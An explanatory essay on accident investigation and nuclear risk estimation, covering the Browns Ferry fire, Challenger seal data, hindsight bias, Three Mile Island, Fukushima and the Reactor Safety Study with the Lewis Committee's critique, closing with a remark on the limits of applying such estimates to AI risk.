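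If Perrow is right, society may have to simplify the most dangerous systems or give them up, whereas Reason's account gives managers good grounds to look for latent conditions before an accident. The four inquiries support Reason somewhat more, since people had warnings of at least three of the accidents. DW's *Japan's 'man-made' disaster* (2012) reports that the Fukushima inquiry thought the direct causes of that accident were foreseeable too. But inquiries can find warnings more easily than they can judge how clear those warnings were before the accident.

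### A fire at Browns Ferry

In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the sealing foam around electrical cables. The fire burned for about seven hours and disabled all the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor, because their cables ran close together. For several hours, the operators couldn't open the relief valves to lower the reactor's pressure, and most of the remaining pumps were too weak to force water in against it. A small pump meant for the control rods kept supplying water until the operators regained control of the valves, and the core didn't melt.

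The fire is strong evidence that the cooling systems were not independent, but the last pump working that day is very weak evidence that it was reliable. A pump that fails 1% of the time would have had a 99% chance of working, and one that fails half the time would have had a 50% chance. Seeing the pump work once therefore only roughly doubles the odds that it is the more reliable kind.

To turn a near miss into a probability of disaster, an analyst has to multiply two numbers:

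P(meltdown per year) = P(such a fire per year) × P(meltdown | such a fire)

American reactors of this general type had run for about 200 reactor-years by then (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). If we assume one such fire every 200 reactor-years, a 1% chance of meltdown during a fire gives one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years, and a 10% chance gives one in 2,000. We can learn little from the fire itself about which chance is closer to the truth.

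Engineers who tried to calculate that second probability ran into the same difficulty. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) describe the calculation in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Several relief valves had failed some time after the fire began, and the analysts assumed that such valves fail at a constant rate, with the observed time as their average life. On that assumption, 39% would fail within half that time. If heat instead had to build up before any valve failed, perhaps none would. Lewis and colleagues saw no prior reason to think the constant-rate model was correct, and they thought a similar model for repairs was extremely dubious, because a repair always takes some minimum time. The estimate of how close the plant came to a meltdown therefore depends partly on the model.

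### Why the counts are a poor guide to probability

The five to seven failures in each accident don't show how many a disaster normally requires, because investigators start from an accident and work out which lapses preceded it. Their findings help to estimate P(lapse | accident), but a forecaster needs P(accident | lapse), which also depends on how often people made the same lapse without an accident.

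The President's Commission on the accident at Three Mile Island cited testimony from a shift supervisor that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room. The alarms may well have made the operators' job harder. But if they were always lit, they were lit on every safe day too, so they would not have helped anyone predict when the accident would happen. We know about them only because there was an accident. Similar plants that ran without one may have had just as many alarms lit, but no accident inquiry would have recorded them.

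Challenger shows how much can change when somebody adds the uneventful cases. Before the launch, engineers and managers discussed the flights on which seals had suffered damage, and these showed no clear pattern, because damage had occurred in both cool and warm weather. The flights without damage had all been warm:

| Temperature of the joint | Flights | Flights with seal damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
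| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

Damage occurred on every cool flight but on only 15% of the warm ones. Nobody could see this difference by looking only at the seven flights with damage. Similarly, nobody can tell how dangerous a lapse usually is by looking only at accident reports.

Hindsight makes the problem worse. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about little-known events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how the events had supposedly ended. Those who were told an outcome gave it a higher probability than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. The outcome they were given also affected which details they judged relevant. An investigator who knows that a shuttle exploded may similarly see a waiver as a necessary step towards the explosion, even though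 earlier waivers had led to nothing worse than damaged seals.

Even so, some findings of foreseeability are sound. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, the Challenger inquiry concluded that managers had failed to prevent a predictable accident. Thiokol's engineers had argued against the launch the night before, so hindsight can't have influenced their judgement. Evidence recorded before an accident is a more reliable guide to whether it was foreseeable than what people say afterwards.

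Investigators' methods also affect what they find. Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel studied eight investigation manuals in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009) and found that all relied on "complex linear" models of accidents, in which failures and weakened defences combine along a path to the harm, much as in Reason's picture. A manual that directs investigators to look for faults in people, technology and organisations will lead them to report such faults. The study didn't measure how often investigators miss something, so it doesn't show how large the effect is, but it gives reason to doubt that two inquiries with different methods would count the same number of failures.

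The inquiries into Fukushima disagreed about the physical causes. TEPCO blamed the tsunami, while the parliamentary commission thought the earthquake might have damaged safety equipment in reactor 1 before the tsunami arrived. The commission's account adds a technical failure to the count, though both accounts describe the same accident.

Eastern is the exception among the four, because its records included mistakes that caused no accident, and investigators could compare it with other airlines. Three other American airlines flew the same type of engine with essentially the same procedure. Two had never had to shut down an engine because of the detectors, and the third had done so four times. The NTSB could therefore show that Eastern had made this kind of mistake unusually often, as well as that a lapse had preceded the accident.

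### What the Reactor Safety Study predicted

A fault tree can avoid some of these problems because it doesn't need a record of accidents. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes how Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed to calculate the probabilities of a vast number of chains of component failures and add them up. The resulting report, the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), took 60 people three years and cost about four million dollars.

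The Reactor Safety Study estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, with a range from one in 4,000 to one in 100,000. For the 100 American reactors expected by about 1980, this meant one chance in 200 each year. Three Mile Island had a meltdown less than four years after the study was published, when American reactors of the type studied had run for roughly 400 reactor-years. The chance of a meltdown by then was about 2% on the central estimate and about 10% on the most pessimistic figure in the range.

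Someone who took the record at that moment would have estimated one meltdown in 400 reactor-years, 50 times the predicted rate. But choosing to measure straight after an accident exaggerates the rate, and no American power reactor has melted since. These reactors have now run for around 5,000 reactor-years. The study's estimate implies an expected 0.25 meltdowns in that time, and so a probability of at least one of

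1 − e⁻⁰·²⁵ ≈ 22%

One meltdown is therefore more than the study predicted, but not very surprising. Rates several times higher or lower would also be consistent with one meltdown, so it doesn't confirm the study's figure.

If we apply the American estimate to similar water-cooled reactors worldwide, using a round figure of 15,000 reactor-years, we would expect 0.75 meltdowns. There have been four, but three of them happened at Fukushima and had a shared cause, so there have been only two accidents. Under the estimate, the probability of four or more independent meltdowns is about 0.7%, so four would be strong evidence against it. The probability of two or more accidents is about 17%, so two is much weaker evidence. The comparison leaves out Chernobyl, which was a different type of reactor. The study covered only American plants, and its authors warned against applying the rate to later ones,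 which they expected to be safer.

The NRC had already asked a group of experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. They reported in September 1978, six months before Three Mile Island. They couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bounds were "greatly understated". They blamed thin data, questionable statistics and poor treatment of common-cause failures. They also found that the study underestimated people's ability to improvise, as the operators had at Browns Ferry, and often used cautious figures, which would make the risk look higher. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that there was no way of telling.

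The treatment of control rods shows how wide the bounds should have been. Each rod had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing to enter the reactor, and the authors wanted the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. They calculated it on two assumptions:

- If the rods fail independently, the chance is 0.0001³, or 10⁻¹².
- If 1% of single failures come from a cause that stops all three rods, the chance is 0.01 × 0.0001, or 10⁻⁶.

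They then took the geometric mean of the two, which is 10⁻⁹. An ordinary average would have been about 500 times as high. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". They saw no good reason for either choice and would have preferred a range to a single number.

They also compared the study with operating experience. In 659 reactor-years, inspectors had found one emergency shutdown system out of order. If monthly tests leave such a fault undiscovered for two weeks on average, the system would fail about 6 of every 100,000 times it was needed. That rate was four to five times the study's figure, and it too rested on a single failure.

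Some disagreed with the verdict. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's average was probably 12 times too high, but also found the error bars too narrow by a factor of 13. Lowering the average that much gives a rate of one meltdown in 240,000 reactor-years. At that rate, there would be only about a 2% chance of even one American meltdown in 5,000 reactor-years, so the record counts against the correction. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper named after the study's report number, cites a finding by the Electric Power Research Institute that the bounds were perhaps understated, but not necessarily "greatly". The NRC largely accepted the Lewis Committee's review. WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, quotes the NRC as saying that it no longer regarded the study's figure for the overall risk as reliable.

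Lewis and colleagues nevertheless called the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. One of them, Frank von Hippel, doubted that it could ever show with high confidence that the risk was far below the level experience alone had established. The others thought it already useful for showing which routes to an accident matter most. The study had identified small leaks, human error and "transients" (events that require the reactor to shut down) as important contributors to the risk. They complained that the NRC had not changed its priorities to match. Three Mile Island began with a transient, turned into a small leak when the valve stuck, and became a meltdown because the operators misunderstood it.

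The ranking was less reliable for causes outside the reactor's own machinery. The Reactor Safety Study had concluded that earthquakes and fires added very little to the risk, but Lewis and colleagues were unconvinced. They pointed out that nobody can prove a fault tree complete, so an analyst can only try to show that whatever is missing adds little risk. The Browns Ferry fire had already cast doubt on the conclusion about fires, and the Fukushima accident later did the same for earthquakes and the tsunamis they cause.

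Jackson and colleagues trace today's models of AI risk back to this study, but its reactor figures can't be applied to AI. Lewis and colleagues supported numerical estimates where there were enough data, or experts with enough experience to supply credible probabilities. They worried most about expert judgement on events no one had experienced, such as the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel. An AI catastrophe is at least as far outside anyone's experience. Where there were too few data, Lewis and colleagues recommended using the method to work out how an accident could unfold, giving upper and lower limits where possible and leaving the rest without a number.
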